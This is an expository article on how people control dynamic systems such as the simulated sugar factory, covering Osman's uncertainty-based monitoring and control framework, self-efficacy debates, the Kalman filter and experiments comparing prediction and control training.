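# How people control complex dynamic systems: reducing uncertainty by predicting, monitoring and learning

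## What controlling a dynamic system involves, and where the uncertainty comes from

A dynamic system is one whose present state depends on its earlier states as well as on what people do to it now. Chemical plants, aircraft, supply chains and the human body are all examples. When a person with diabetes injects insulin, the last meal and the last dose are still changing their blood sugar, and the new dose takes time to work. Controlling such a system means bringing it to a target and holding it there. Psychologists, engineers and management researchers have studied how people do this, and how they fail, since about the 1960s.

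Holt and Osman (2017), in *Approaches to Cognitive Modeling in Dynamic Systems Control*, define the task as making a series of interrelated decisions while interacting with a dynamic system that creates subjective uncertainty, in order to reach and keep a goal state or to find out what the system can do. Subjective uncertainty means that the person is unsure about the system's state, its workings or the effect of an action. The person is usually called the operator, whether they run a refinery or a computer simulation of one.

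The psychologist Berndt Brehmer, in a paper in Collyer's *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium* (1992), explained the task with the example of a fire chief who gets reports from a spotter plane and sends units to forest fires. No single order puts the fire out. Each order limits the next, because units sent north are not available in the south. The fire changes partly because of the units and partly on its own, so the chief has to judge how much of any change the units caused. Brehmer added a fourth feature, that all this happens in real time. The fire grows before the units arrive, so the chief must send enough of them for the larger area it will cover by then. In many laboratory tasks, the system pauses until the operator's next move, so time pressure is a common addition to the definition rather than a part of it.

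### The sugar factory

The best-known laboratory task of this kind is a simulated sugar factory, which Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent introduced in 1984. On every trial the participant chooses how many workers to employ, and the computer then shows how much sugar the factory has produced. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the rule behind it:

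output now = 2 × workers now − previous output

Workers are counted in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons. Both range from 1 to 12, and a result outside that range is set to the nearest limit. Most versions also add a small random term, which is −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability in *Outcome Evaluation and Procedural Knowledge in Implicit Learning* (Fum and Stocco, 2003). Participants see the last output and a graph of the earlier ones, but are never shown the rule. In the usual set-up, production starts at 6 and the target is 9.

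The number of workers is the input, a variable the operator can set. The amount of sugar produced is the output, the variable the operator wants to bring to a target. The state of a system is the set of values its variables have at one moment, and here the last output is the only part of the state that matters for the next trial. The figure the operator sees after each decision is feedback, and the random term is noise.

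The rule is short enough to work through by hand, and it is easiest to leave the noise out at first.

| Starting output | Workers on trials 1 to 4 | Output on trials 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 12, 6, 12, 6 |
| 7 | 8, 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9, 9 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 9, 9 | 1, 9, 9, 9 |

In the first row, the operator wants an output of 9, hires 9 workers and waits for the factory to settle, but it never does. If the workforce stays the same, an output that is 3 below that number on one trial is 3 above it on the next, and the gap never shrinks. Hiring 9 workers is right when the factory has just produced 9, as the second row shows. To reach the target, the operator needs to hire the number halfway between the last output and the target, which is 8 workers after an output of 7 and 10 after an output of 11. The right action depends on the current state, so no fixed setting can solve the task.

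In the third row, production starts at 6, so the halfway number is 7.5, but the workforce can only be set in whole hundreds. A workforce of 7 gives an output of 8, and a workforce of 8 gives 10. Because twice a whole number is always even, an even output leads to another even output, and the operator can keep missing the target indefinitely. The only way to reach 9 is to push production to its lower limit. Cutting the workforce to 3 brings production down to 1, raising it to 5 then brings production to 9, and a workforce of 9 keeps it there. In Buchner and colleagues' full table of 144 combinations of last output and workforce, only six lead to exactly 9. An operator who judged each decision by its immediate result would never cut the workforce to 3, since that takes production further from the target than doing nothing would.

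Leaving the controls alone is even worse once the noise is back in. If the factory's output is at 9 and the operator keeps 9 workers, each random step carries over to the next trial with its sign reversed, and each trial adds a new one. Ignoring the limits, the typical error grows from about 0.8 after one trial to about 2.4 after nine. An operator can't predict the random term, but can use feedback to keep errors from accumulating. Recalculating the halfway number after every output cancels the old errors and leaves only the newest.

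### Sources of uncertainty

What the participant in the sugar factory mainly lacks is structural knowledge: knowledge of which inputs affect which outputs, in which direction and how strongly. The German psychologist Joachim Funke has built many laboratory systems on one general pattern, which Funke, in *Dealing with Dynamic Systems*, writes as a matrix equation. The next outputs are the present outputs times one set of weights, plus the present inputs times another. In the sugar factory the first weight is −1 and the second is 2. With more variables the weights become hard to guess from watching. Funke (2001), in *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement*, gives a system with two inputs, A and B, and two outputs, Y and Z:

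next Y = 2 × A

next Z = 3 × A − 2 × B + 0.5 × Y + 0.9 × Z

Suppose every variable starts at zero, and an operator sets A to 10 for one step and then returns it to zero. Z first rises to 30. On the next step, with both inputs at zero, it rises to 37 because Y has passed on part of A's effect. After that, it falls by a tenth at each step. An operator who looked only at the first result would estimate the effect of A at 30 and couldn't explain the further rise of 7.

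Some systems also contain variables that the operator cannot see. In Moro, a simulation of a nomadic people in the southern Sahara, the participant acts as a development worker. They may hear that the cattle have too little water, but they have to ask for the number of wells, the ground water level and the size of the herd, because the experimenter tells them only what they ask for. Funke points out that this kind of opacity comes from how the experimenter presents the system, not from the system itself. The same equations can run with all of the variables displayed or only half of them. Hidden variables affect the operator in much the same way as unknown structure, but adding a gauge can remove the problem immediately.

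Delay adds a further difficulty, and Brehmer, in Collyer's report, takes it apart with the fire chief again. Units may be slow to respond to an order, which engineers call dead time. Carrying the order out takes time as well, and engineers call that the time constant. Or the units may act promptly and report late. The chief sees the same thing in every case, a gap between giving an order and learning its result, and cannot tell from the gap alone where the delay lies. But the remedies differ. Slow action means the chief must give orders before the need arises. Slow reporting means the chief must work out which units have already finished and could go elsewhere. (How badly people cope with delays is a large subject in itself.)

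The system also changes in ways that the operator did not cause. Some of these changes are random, like the extra term in the sugar factory. Others have a pattern or a cause, like the wind that drives the fire, or Z in Funke's example, which loses a tenth of its value at each step whatever anyone does. The two kinds may look alike on a screen for a long time.

Operators can also doubt their own skill, even when they understand the process quite well. Brehmer describes a process operator who runs a plant below its best level because the best level would demand more interventions, and who doubts whether they could cope with the problems that might come up there.

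Learning can remove only some of this uncertainty. *The future of problem solving research is not complexity, but dynamic uncertainty* (Osman and Verduga Palencia, 2019) uses the standard terms for the two parts. Epistemic uncertainty is a person's lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty is the noisiness of the conditions themselves. *Dealing with Uncertain Situations* (Alquist and Baumeister) makes a similar distinction but calls the first part "subjective" and the second "objective". Holt and Osman use "subjective uncertainty" more broadly, counting both random fluctuation and limited knowledge among its causes. Experience can reduce uncertainty about the system's structure, the length of a delay and one's own skill. It can also reduce uncertainty about unseen variables, but only where the operator can measure them or infer them from their effects. With practice, the operator can learn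 the usual size of the random steps but not what the next one will be.

In the sugar factory, an operator who knew the rule perfectly would still hit exactly 9 on only one trial in three, because of the noise. Experimenters therefore count 8, 9 and 10 as hits, which would give the perfect operator about five hits in six trials, or 25 in a block of 30. The 38 students whom Buchner and colleagues tested averaged 7.6 hits in their first 30 trials. They did not know about the wider scoring band, so they may have tried to correct outputs that already counted. Even so, noise accounts for only about five of the missing hits. More than 17 have other causes, probably mostly ignorance of the rule.

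Researchers use different, sometimes conflicting, terms for the origin of a change. For Funke, "exogenous" variables are the ones the participant sets, and "endogenous" variables are the ones that respond. *Dealing with Dynamic Systems* swaps the two labels at one point while describing a single system. *Approaches to Learning to Control Dynamic Uncertainty* (2015) uses "exogenous" for changes that result from the participant's actions and "endogenous" for changes from mechanisms inside the system. In operations research, "exogenous" means nearly the opposite. *Modeling uncertainty*, which lists twelve kinds of uncertainty in sequential decisions, applies it to customer demand, equipment failures and weather delays. From here on, "self-generated change" means change in the system caused by the operator's own actions. "Environmental change" means change that would have happened without the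 operator's action, whether it arises inside or outside the system. Operators need to know the size of each more than anything else, but it is also the hardest thing for them to see. Dayan, Harvey and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic decision making*, report that the psychologist Magda Osman reviewed work from engineering to neuroscience and found that all of it addressed the same question of how people isolate the effects of their actions from effects that arise independently.

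### Research traditions and their simulated worlds

Researchers in several fields studied this question. In process control, they observed and interviewed the operators of industrial equipment such as baking ovens. In British experimental psychology, Broadbent wanted to know what people learn when they control something they cannot describe. Buchner (1995), in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving*, describes an early task of Broadbent's in which participants set the interval between buses and the price of parking in a city, which changed the number of passengers per bus and the parking space available. Broadbent deliberately limited the task to two equations to make the psychology easier to analyse. In Germany, Dietrich Dörner, dissatisfied with intelligence tests and with puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, used a much more complex task. Participants spent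 eight two-hour sessions as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated town with more than 2,000 connected variables, and their only goal was to make the town prosper. Management researchers used simulated companies and supply chains, in which the operator orders stock that arrives late. By the end of the 1990s, reviews in that field, such as *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, were treating the work on dynamic decisions and the work on complex problems as one literature.

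These traditions came to share a method, the microworld, which is a computer-simulated system that a participant tries to control. Researchers needed it because a paper questionnaire cannot react to what the participant does, so it cannot reproduce a situation that changes with every decision. Brehmer compares a microworld to a woodcut portrait, which keeps the important features of a face and drops the detail.

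It is debatable whether microworlds keep the important features, but one comparison offers some evidence that they do. Managers from German and Swiss companies did better at Moro than students. They knew no more about developing countries than the students did, but they gathered more information, planned more and checked the results of their decisions more often. This suggests that the simulation draws on habits people acquire at work, although managers and students differ in many other ways.

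Other experiments show how much the cover story matters. In one that Buchner describes, participants controlled a system governed by the same equations but presented either as an abstract machine with three dials and three gauges or as a cherry tree with water, light and warmth to regulate. The machine group learned a good deal about the system, while the cherry tree group learned nothing, presumably because they held on to what they already believed about trees. In another, participants fought the same simulated epidemic, labelled either smallpox or influenza, and those who thought it was smallpox took more time and controlled it better. A realistic setting can help by making people care, but it can also hurt by leading them to rely on wrong beliefs, so adding realism does not by itself make a microworld a better instrument.

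Funke's main complaint is that studies using different microworlds are hard to compare. Researchers have built each microworld separately, with its own equations and story, so when two studies disagree it is hard to know whether the experimental treatment or some peculiarity of the task is responsible. *Dealing with Dynamic Systems* found that ten years of such work in the German-speaking countries had revealed no stable phenomena, apart from a general tendency for thinking to break down under too much information. In the largest simulations nobody could calculate the best decision, so nobody could be sure that one participant had done better than another. Small tasks have peculiarities too. When Fum and Stocco moved the sugar factory's target from 9 to 3 and changed nothing else, the average number of hits in the first phase rose from 7.3 to 10.6.

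Funke responded by giving up physical likeness and building systems from known equations that make the same demands as real ones. Osman and Verduga Palencia defend artificial tasks on similar grounds. They call the sugar factory "obviously not a realistic task" but value it because theory and formal models can turn its results into predictions that further experiments can test. But *Complex Problem Solving Beyond the Psychometric Approach*, a 2018 collection edited by Schoppek, Funke and colleagues, includes a plea for more ecological validity, meaning tasks closer to the situations they represent. The defence of artificial tasks is strongest for studying how a feature of a task, such as delay or noise, changes what people do, because an experimenter can vary that feature and keep the rest constant. It gives much less reason to expect that a person's score in a simulated sugar factory will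 predict how well they would run a real one.

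## How judged uncertainty guides monitoring and action

The mathematical complexity of a system is a poor guide to how hard people will find it to control. Most people control the sugar factory badly, even though its rule fits on one line. They do better at some tasks that would take pages of mathematics to describe, because they find rules of thumb that simplify them. Magda Osman presented an alternative, the monitoring and control framework, in a 2010 review in *Psychological Bulletin*. Its main thesis is that control tasks are uncertain environments, and that how uncertain people judge them to be guides how they monitor and control them as they try to reduce that uncertainty.

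Osman's book of the same year, *Controlling Uncertainty*, explains why. Since Dörner's work in the 1970s, experimenters had varied the number of variables in a system, the connections between them and how much of the system people could see. They could explain why a particular system was hard to control, but not what makes systems hard to control in general. Measures from computer science, such as the number of possibilities a solver would have to search, did not predict people's behavior either. Osman proposed describing systems by their uncertainty instead, because uncertainty can connect a description of the system with a description of the person controlling it.

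That means keeping track of four things over time. The first two are the changes in the system that people judge to have happened independently of their actions, and the rare changes of this kind that have a large effect on everything else. The other two are how confident people are that they can predict the changes and how confident they are that they can control them. Someone can have one kind of confidence without the other. For example, a harbour master can predict the tide but can't change it, and a driver can hold a car in its lane on a gusty day without predicting the gusts.

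Osman said in a statement carried by Medical Xpress (*Controlling uncertainty*, 2010) that people need to monitor what they are doing as well as the world around them. An operator who loses track of their own actions can't work out which changes those actions caused.

### One operator, five trials

Suppose an operator takes over the sugar factory when it has just produced 6 thousand tons and the target is 9 thousand. The operator doesn't know the rule (output is twice the workers minus the previous output) or that random noise is added to it. In this example, the noise values are −1, 0, +1, 0 and −1.

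| Trial | Workers (hundreds) | Output the operator expects | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| 2 | 9 | about 11 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | no clear expectation | 12 |
| 4 | 9 | about 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | about 9 | 9 |

The operator starts out unsure and guesses that every hundred workers make a thousand tons. They hire 900 workers, expect 9,000 tons and get 11,000. Perhaps the workers produce more than the operator thought, or perhaps production varies on its own. The operator must then choose between pressing on towards the target and testing the system to learn more. Pressing on would mean cutting the workforce, say to 700, and output would then fall to about 3,000 tons. The operator would then make a large upward correction, and would probably blame their own clumsiness for the swings.

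This operator instead probes the factory by keeping the workforce the same. Output falls to 7. More productive workers can't explain a fall when the number of workers hasn't changed, so the operator drops that idea and becomes less confident about predicting the factory. On trial 3 output jumps to 12, and they begin to suspect that high output follows low output and vice versa. They test this on trial 4, expecting output to fall to about 7. It falls to 6, so they become more confident that they can predict the factory. They have no reason yet to feel more confident about controlling it, since they predicted the swing but didn't try to stop it. On trial 5 they expect output to rebound from its low level, so they reason that the factory needs fewer than 9 workers. They hire 8 and hit the target.

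Many theories of action include a comparison of expected with actual results. *Using Eye Movements to Understand Sense of Control in Situated Action*, for example, describes this comparison at the scale of single movements, where a mismatch between predicted and actual sensations signals that the action has gone off course. Osman adds the idea that judged uncertainty affects how closely the operator watches and what they try next.

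Psychologists use the term "exploration–exploitation trade-off" for the choice between probing a system and continuing toward the target. Here, exploring kept the operator away from the target for three trials. Osman and Verduga Palencia argue that people need some doubt to accept such a setback, because without it they would not look for more information. They take this point from S. C. Parker's 1920 series of articles on teaching children to think. Like Parker, they treat the ability to leave a doubt unresolved as the mark of an expert.

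Experiments with gambling tasks support part of this. *Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation in an Information-Selective Symmetric Reversal Bandit Task* found that as participants' uncertainty decreased, their choices depended less on the prospect of information and more on the prospect of reward. It also describes an older experiment by Tversky and Edwards in which participants could either observe the outcomes or bet on them. They observed more often if they wrongly believed that the odds were changing. This is close to what Osman's thesis requires, because their behaviour followed their belief rather than the real odds. But trying an option on a gambling machine doesn't change the machine, whereas probing a dynamic system changes its state. The gambling result may not carry over, since in the control task of *Approaches to Learning to Control Dynamic Uncertainty*, a model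 fitted to participants' choices showed no difference in exploration between a noisier and a calmer system.

The operator's success on trial 5 was partly luck, because the rule gave 10 and the random step took off the extra 1. The operator can't see this, so the hit may raise their confidence more than it should. The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming explains such errors in general by noting that people's confidence in their decisions draws on a model of the world and a model of their own mind. Either model may be wrong, so confidence can diverge from performance.

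Controlling a system may distort people's judgment of how uncertain it is. *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures* compared people whose own actions produced uncertain evidence with people who only observed the same evidence. Those who acted saw the changing environment as more stable. If the same holds for industrial plant, operators will tend to underestimate how much the system is changing on its own. On Osman's account, they will then monitor it less than they should.

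Confidence may also need to be divided more finely than Osman divides it. *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning* separates the sense that an action is likely to succeed from the sense that one has enough information to decide well. After trial 5, the operator could reasonably feel fairly sure that small adjustments will work and still know that they only half understand the factory. A single rating of confidence in control would not distinguish these two judgments.

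### Closing gaps, making new ones and settling for enough

Jeffrey Vancouver, an organisational psychologist, explains motivation with control theory, the engineering theory of feedback loops. In his account, people compare their goal with the state they perceive, and act to close the gap. This leads to the awkward prediction that when feedback is ambiguous, people with high self-efficacy (belief in their own ability to succeed at a task) may make less effort, because they think they are closer to the goal than they are.

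In *Two Studies Examining the Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance*, Vancouver, Thompson, Tischner and Putka (2002) had students play a game of deduction. In the first study, they raised the self-efficacy of 43 of 87 students, and those students did worse in the next game. In the second, with 104 students, high self-efficacy led to overconfidence and made logical errors more likely.

Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke replied in *Negative Self-Efficacy and Goal Effects Revisited* (2003). Bandura had developed social-cognitive theory, in which people's beliefs about themselves help determine what they attempt, and Locke was known for research on goal setting. They argued that motivation involves both creating gaps between performance and goals, by setting harder goals, and working to close them. Someone who only closed gaps would stop on reaching the target. They cited nine meta-analyses,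 which pool the results of many studies, as evidence that self-efficacy is associated with better performance.

Control theorists explain new goals with a hierarchy of feedback loops. For example, a person sets a harder sales target to close the larger gap between their current performance and being a good manager. Because a control theorist can always add a higher loop, it is difficult to distinguish the two theories by asking whether people create gaps. The dispute about self-efficacy is easier to test.

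Part of that dispute comes from comparing different things. Across people, those who perform well tend to be confident, partly because they have performed well before. Vancouver's group followed the same people from one game to the next and asked whether a rise in confidence came before a rise or a fall in performance. Confidence and performance can be positively correlated across people but negatively correlated within each person. This doesn't explain the whole dispute, because experiments also support Bandura's side. Robert Wood and Bandura had students manage a simulated organisation, and told some that organisations are easy to control and others that they are not. Those told that control was difficult lost confidence in their ability, even when their targets were easy to reach, and lowered their goals. The others set harder goals and analysed the problem more effectively.

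In the deduction game, a player has to check each guess against all the earlier feedback, and confidence makes checking seem unnecessary. In the simulated organisation, by contrast, the manager has to keep trying through a long run of mixed results, and people who think control is impossible have little reason to. Vancouver, More and Yoder (2008), in *Self-Efficacy and Resource Allocation*, found a pattern consistent with both effects. People who thought they could not succeed put in little or no effort. Effort jumped once success seemed possible, then declined as confidence rose further.

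That curve matters for Osman's framework because confidence in control is central to it. If the curve holds for dynamic systems, making an unsure operator more confident could either keep them from giving up or make them careless, depending on how confident they were to begin with.

Jean-Michel Hoc and René Amalberti studied skilled work such as flying. In *Cognitive Control Dynamics for Reaching a Satisficing Performance in Complex Dynamic Situations* (2007), they described how operators shift between modes of cognitive control, or ways of directing their thinking and attention. Operators can anticipate, using an internal model of what will happen next, or react to what the displays show now. Anticipating takes attention and a reasonably good model, but it gives operators more time. Reacting requires less understanding and works well until events arrive faster than the operator can respond.

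Hoc and Amalberti also held that operators aim for acceptable performance, not the best possible. Attention is limited, and an operator who uses all of it to perfect the present state has none left for the next problem. Brehmer's process operator made this kind of trade by running the plant below its best level for fear of not coping. On this view, a skilled operator may leave a small deviation uncorrected or something unexplained, as long as they feel in control of the situation. Shifts between control modes are hard to observe directly. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, studied them using simulated flight tasks, relating operators' control modes to the stress they were under and to a measure of brain activity.

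The sugar factory shows where these accounts differ. The operator has just hit the target of 9 with 8 workers and does not fully understand why. If only the gap between output and target mattered, they would have no reason to change anything, and keeping 8 workers would bring output down to about 7. On Osman's account, they are still uncertain, so they should keep watching closely and may probe again. Bandura and Locke would expect an operator who believes in their own ability to set a harder goal, such as holding 9 for ten trials. Hoc and Amalberti would expect the operator to treat anything from 8 to 10 as good enough and investigate further only if output left that range. Nobody seems to have run this comparison, although it would need little more than an ordinary microworld and a record of what people do just after their first success.

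### What would count against the framework

Osman's central claim is about judged uncertainty, so a good test has to separate people's judgments from the actual noise in the system. An experimenter could give two groups the same simulated factory and tell one that production is erratic and the other that it follows a strict rule. If Osman is right, the groups should differ in how closely they monitor the output, how long they hold the workforce steady to see what happens, and how soon they start pursuing the target. The framework would lose support if the groups reported different levels of uncertainty but behaved alike, or if behaviour followed the actual noise and people's ratings of uncertainty did not help predict it.

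Wood and Bandura's experiment comes close to this design because it changed people's beliefs about a system without changing the system, and their behaviour changed accordingly. However, it concerned confidence in control and did not separately measure confidence in prediction. The evidence from control tasks with varying noise is more limited. In the 2015 experiment, the uncertainty people reported was related to how well they controlled the system only in the noisier condition, which had 23 participants. There is also some support from neuroscience in *Uncertainty and cognitive control*, where Mushtaq, Bland and Schaefer (2011) reviewed evidence that estimates of uncertainty may play a key role in monitoring and in judging how much control a situation needs. But this mostly means control over one's own attention and responses, which is quite different from running an industrial plant.

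A more serious problem is that the thesis does not specify the direction of the effect. An operator who feels very uncertain might monitor and probe the system more. They might also freeze, or give up on understanding the system and chase the target from one trial to the next. Any of these could count as an influence of judged uncertainty, so to test the thesis, researchers need to predict one of them in advance.

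Alquist and Baumeister's literature review suggests a more precise prediction. In their review, people who lacked facts held back, saved their resources and looked for information, though sometimes in crude and unhelpful ways. People facing an outcome that was not yet determined tended to act. An operator's response may therefore depend on what they think makes the outcome uncertain. An operator who attributes outputs of 11, 7 and 12 to chance has no reason to look for a pattern, while one who thinks they have missed something does. Both may feel equally unsure, so a framework based only on how unsure they feel would not distinguish between them.

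Osman's verbal thesis also leaves out most of what someone would need to simulate an operator. It does not specify how confidence in predicting and confidence in controlling combine, how much a single surprise should lower either of them, or how much doubt makes a person switch from carrying on to testing the system. Formal rules for learning from prediction errors exist, but a modeller would still have to choose one. *An integrative framework for the human sense of control* makes a more exact proposal. It defines controllability by the range of available actions and by how certain, or at least how possible, it is to achieve the desired outcomes. This measure predicted people's preferences in two experiments. Osman's thesis covers much more of what operators do, but it is correspondingly harder to refute.

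The four things to be tracked also contain an ambiguity. Osman uses the changes that occur independently of the operator to describe the system, but identifies them as changes that people *judge* to be independent. If operators wrongly blame themselves for a fall in output, the measure of the system's uncertainty goes down although the system is the same. A researcher who knows the system's equations can avoid this by calculating the real environmental change and recording the operator's judgment separately.

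Researchers on complex problem solving disagree about whether to keep the word "complexity". *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* keeps it and divides it into detectability, explorability and controllability. Detectability is how visibly the largest possible intervention changes an output. The hardest link to detect should determine how easily people can explore the whole system. An experimenter can work out detectability before anyone uses the system, which is an advantage over a measure that depends on judgments. Detectability is high in the sugar factory. From an output of 6, the smallest workforce sends production to its lower limit and the largest sends it to its upper limit. Both changes are much larger than the random step of 1. Since students still did badly, the main difficulty must lie elsewhere, probably in the way a high output lowers the next one.

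The decision researcher Cleotilde Gonzalez points to confusion over whether complexity comes from the environment or from the thinking it requires, and argues that theories will not make predictions until researchers describe both task demands and mental processes precisely. Replacing "complexity" with "uncertainty" does not by itself provide that precision. Osman anticipated this objection, conceding in the book that the change could look like "a sleight of hand", but answered that the two differ and that uncertainty is easier to specify. Osman and Verduga Palencia add a practical reason for the change. They argue that the old label has isolated the field, and that talking about decisions under dynamic uncertainty would connect it with cognitive science and computer science, where researchers could use the field's long experience in designing tasks.

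These are good reasons to study uncertainty, but they don't show that uncertainty is the only thing that makes control difficult. If the sugar factory had no noise and its rule were printed on the screen, the operator could calculate the result of any action exactly, but would still have to find the detour through the lower limit that an even output requires. That is a planning problem, and more information about the factory would not remove it. Osman's later work also suggests that the 2010 thesis is not enough. In 2017, Holt and Osman still described the processes behind exploring and controlling dynamic systems as not well understood, and looked for progress in formal models of how people learn causes and combine simple strategies with reward.

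## Predicting the next state

When someone turns the tap in a shower, the new mix of water takes a few seconds to reach them, so the temperature they feel reflects an earlier position of the tap. If they turn it further each time the water feels cold, the hot water already in the pipe will scald them. They need to estimate how hot the coming water will be and adjust the tap accordingly. *Prediction and Control in a Dynamic Environment* (Osman and Speekenbrink, 2012) gives the example of power station operators, who match the station's output to the demand they expect. If they waited for demand to change, they might not adjust the output quickly enough when the weather suddenly turned cold.

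Some control works without an explicit forecast. A thermostat only compares the room's temperature with its setting, which is enough because a room cools slowly. Operators can also repeat what worked the last time the system was in a similar state. But when actions take effect late and the system keeps changing in the meantime, an operator who responds only to the current reading may be correcting an error that no longer exists.

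Operators predict the next state using an internal model, which is their knowledge of how the system works. In the sugar factory, a perfect internal model would be the rule itself (output is twice the workers minus the previous output). If the factory has just produced 7, an operator can use the rule forwards to predict that 8 workers will produce 2 × 8 − 7 = 9. The operator can also use it backwards to work out that producing 9 takes (9 + 7) / 2 = 8 workers. Researchers who study movement call the first a forward model and the second an inverse model. Someone who knows one may not be able to use the other, especially when there are several inputs to set.

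Few internal models are this explicit. Tikhonov and DeDeo (2023), in *Prediction, Explanation, and Control*, describe internal models as largely tacit, so people can put only part of what they know into words. Operators also work from incomplete data, because they look at their instruments only from time to time, even when the process is continuous. Goillau (1978), in *Developments in Predictive Displays for Discrete and Continuous Tasks*, concludes that their picture of the process must rest on separate samples. It is therefore reasonable to describe prediction as a series of steps.

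### The predict-and-correct cycle

Osman's framework leaves open how much a single surprise should change an operator's mind. For simple systems, engineers have had an exact answer since 1960, when Rudolf Kalman published the method that bears his name, the Kalman filter. Let x be the operator's estimate of the state, u the action they take and y the next reading. The cycle then runs as follows:

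predict: p = f(x, u)

observe: e = y − p

correct: new x = p + K × e

Here f is the internal model, p is the predicted state and e is the prediction error, the difference between the predicted and the observed state. K is the gain, a number between 0 and 1. With a gain of 0 the operator ignores the reading and keeps the prediction, and with a gain of 1 they drop the prediction and adopt the reading. The best value depends on how uncertain each of them is:

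K = V / (V + R)

V is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. A variance is an average squared error, so a variance of 4 corresponds to a typical error of 2.

The operator of a sugar factory with an unreliable gauge estimates that it has just produced 6, with a variance of 4, and hires 8 workers. The rule predicts an output of 10. Any error in the old estimate carries over to the prediction with its sign reversed, which leaves its variance at 4. If the factory's own randomness, or process noise, adds 1, the prediction's variance, V, is 5. The gauge now reads 12, and its measurement variance is also 5. The gain, K, is 5 / (5 + 5) = 0.5, so the operator should move halfway from the prediction to the reading, to 11. The variance of this new estimate is (1 − K) × V, or 2.5, which is lower than the variance of either the prediction or the reading.

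On the next trial V is only 3.5, so the gain drops to about 0.41. If the operator keeps updating the estimate this way, the gain levels off at about 0.36. It never reaches zero, because the process noise makes the old estimate a little out of date on every trial.

In the ordinary sugar factory the gauge is exact, so R is zero and the gain is 1. Participants can see the current output, so they don't need to estimate it. Their prediction errors come from either the random term or a wrong idea of the rule, and the formula doesn't help them tell which, because it treats the internal model as correct. To learn the rule, they must make a further correction, using the error to change f instead of x.

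The formula is a standard for judging people's predictions and doesn't show how they make them. It is the best possible method for a linear system whose rule and variances the operator knows, but people in control tasks usually know neither. They might come close to it with a rule of thumb, or not at all. There is some evidence that people take the precision of a prediction into account. O'Reilly, Jbabdi and colleagues gave people a spatial task that they could do either by learning from separate past events or by projecting a continuous movement forward. When the experimenters changed how precise each kind of prediction could be, participants shifted from one to the other. The direction of this shift is consistent with the formula, but people could make it without calculating anything like a gain.

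### Training people to predict and training them to control

If control depends on prediction, practice in predicting a system should help people control it, as many theories imply. In Faison Gibson and colleagues' neural network model of control, for example, one part learns to predict the result of an action and another chooses the action that should bring the system closest to the goal. General theories of learning from reward even treat practice in predicting and practice in controlling as equivalent, since both produce prediction errors.

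Osman and Speekenbrink tested this with 60 students, who played members of a medical research team. A patient's level of neurotransmitter release depended on its previous level, random noise and injections of three hormones. One hormone raised the level, another lowered it and the third had no effect. Half of the participants, the controllers, set the dose of each hormone from 0 to 100 and tried to bring the level from 178 down to 62 and keep it there. The other half, the predictors, were each paired with one controller. They saw the doses that controller had chosen, predicted the resulting level and then saw the actual one, so both groups had the same information about the system. After 40 trials, everyone took two control tests of 20 trials each, the second with a new target. The noise was low (a standard deviation of 4) for half of the pairs and high (16) for the other half.

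Both groups learned, and both performed worse with noise. In the first control test, the controllers did better for the first ten trials, after which the two groups did not differ significantly.

Accounts differ on what this shows about transfer. According to the article's abstract, people gained knowledge flexible enough to transfer to tests of both control and prediction. Usher, Tsetsos and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of decision-making*, an editorial introducing the article, wrote that people who had learned by controlling could transfer their knowledge to prediction "but not vice versa". An earlier conference abstract, *Prediction vs. Control* (Osman and Speekenbrink, 2009), reported that starting with control brought only limited gains, and that people who had learned by predicting knew more about how the hormones worked.

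The full results agree most closely with the editorial. Osman and Speekenbrink compared the predictors' first ten trials of control with the controllers' first ten trials of learning, when the controllers knew nothing about the system. They found no significant difference, so 40 trials of prediction had given the predictors no detectable initial advantage. The abstract's claim is based on how quickly the predictors then caught up. But the controllers also improved after their first ten trials and made no significant gains later, so ten trials of practice may have been enough for anyone, with or without training in prediction.

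A second experiment tested transfer in the other direction. It used an intermediate amount of noise and added questions in which people had to work out the level, or one of the doses, from the other values. Controllers answered as accurately as predictors, which doesn't match the 2009 abstract, and they predicted the level about as well as predictors had during training. The method section describes two groups of 15 (the abstract gives a total of 28), and an experiment that small could easily miss a moderate difference. The predictors again had no advantage when they first took control.

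Osman and Speekenbrink suggest that predictors learn to compare the outcome with what they expected, and that controllers learn to compare it with their goal as well. The inverse model may also explain part of the difference, because it requires controllers to choose a combination of doses. With three hormones and doses that go up in whole units, there are more than a million combinations. Predictors don't have to choose one, and forecasting the result of one combination accurately doesn't show which to try. A bad dose also leaves controllers further from the target on the next trial, whereas a bad prediction has no effect on the system.

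Tikhonov and DeDeo compared the same two skills with a third, explanation, in four experiments with a simple chatbot. The chatbot had four states, each displayed as an emoji, and participants could reply with one of two emojis. The chatbot's next state depended on its current state and the reply. In an easy version, six of the eight combinations of state and reply each had a fixed next state. In a hard version, only three did, and the rest were partly random.

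In the first two experiments, 97 and 266 people exchanged 45 messages with the chatbot and then each answered 20 questions, all of one kind. Prediction questions asked for the chatbot's most likely next message, control questions asked which reply would most likely produce a given message, and explanation questions asked which of two earlier replies had caused the last message. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. An answer counted as correct if it was the likelier one given what that participant had seen. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the two experiments combined.

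| Chatbot and question format | Prediction | Explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, all messages visible | 74 | 61 | 79 |
| Hard, all messages visible | 49 | 54 | 69 |
| Hard, middle message hidden | 51 | 49 | 61 |

With the hard chatbot, people could still choose a useful reply even though their predictions were no better than guesses. This poses a problem for the idea that control is built on prediction. However, participants had learned by choosing replies themselves, and Tikhonov and DeDeo point out that this is more like the control task than the other two.

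In their third experiment, they gave 240 people all three tasks to see whether those who were good at one were good at the others. The correlations were weak and inconsistent. But they calculated that, with only five questions for each combination of task and format, the correlation would be about 0.17 even if some people had a usable internal model, the rest were guessing, and nothing else affected scores.

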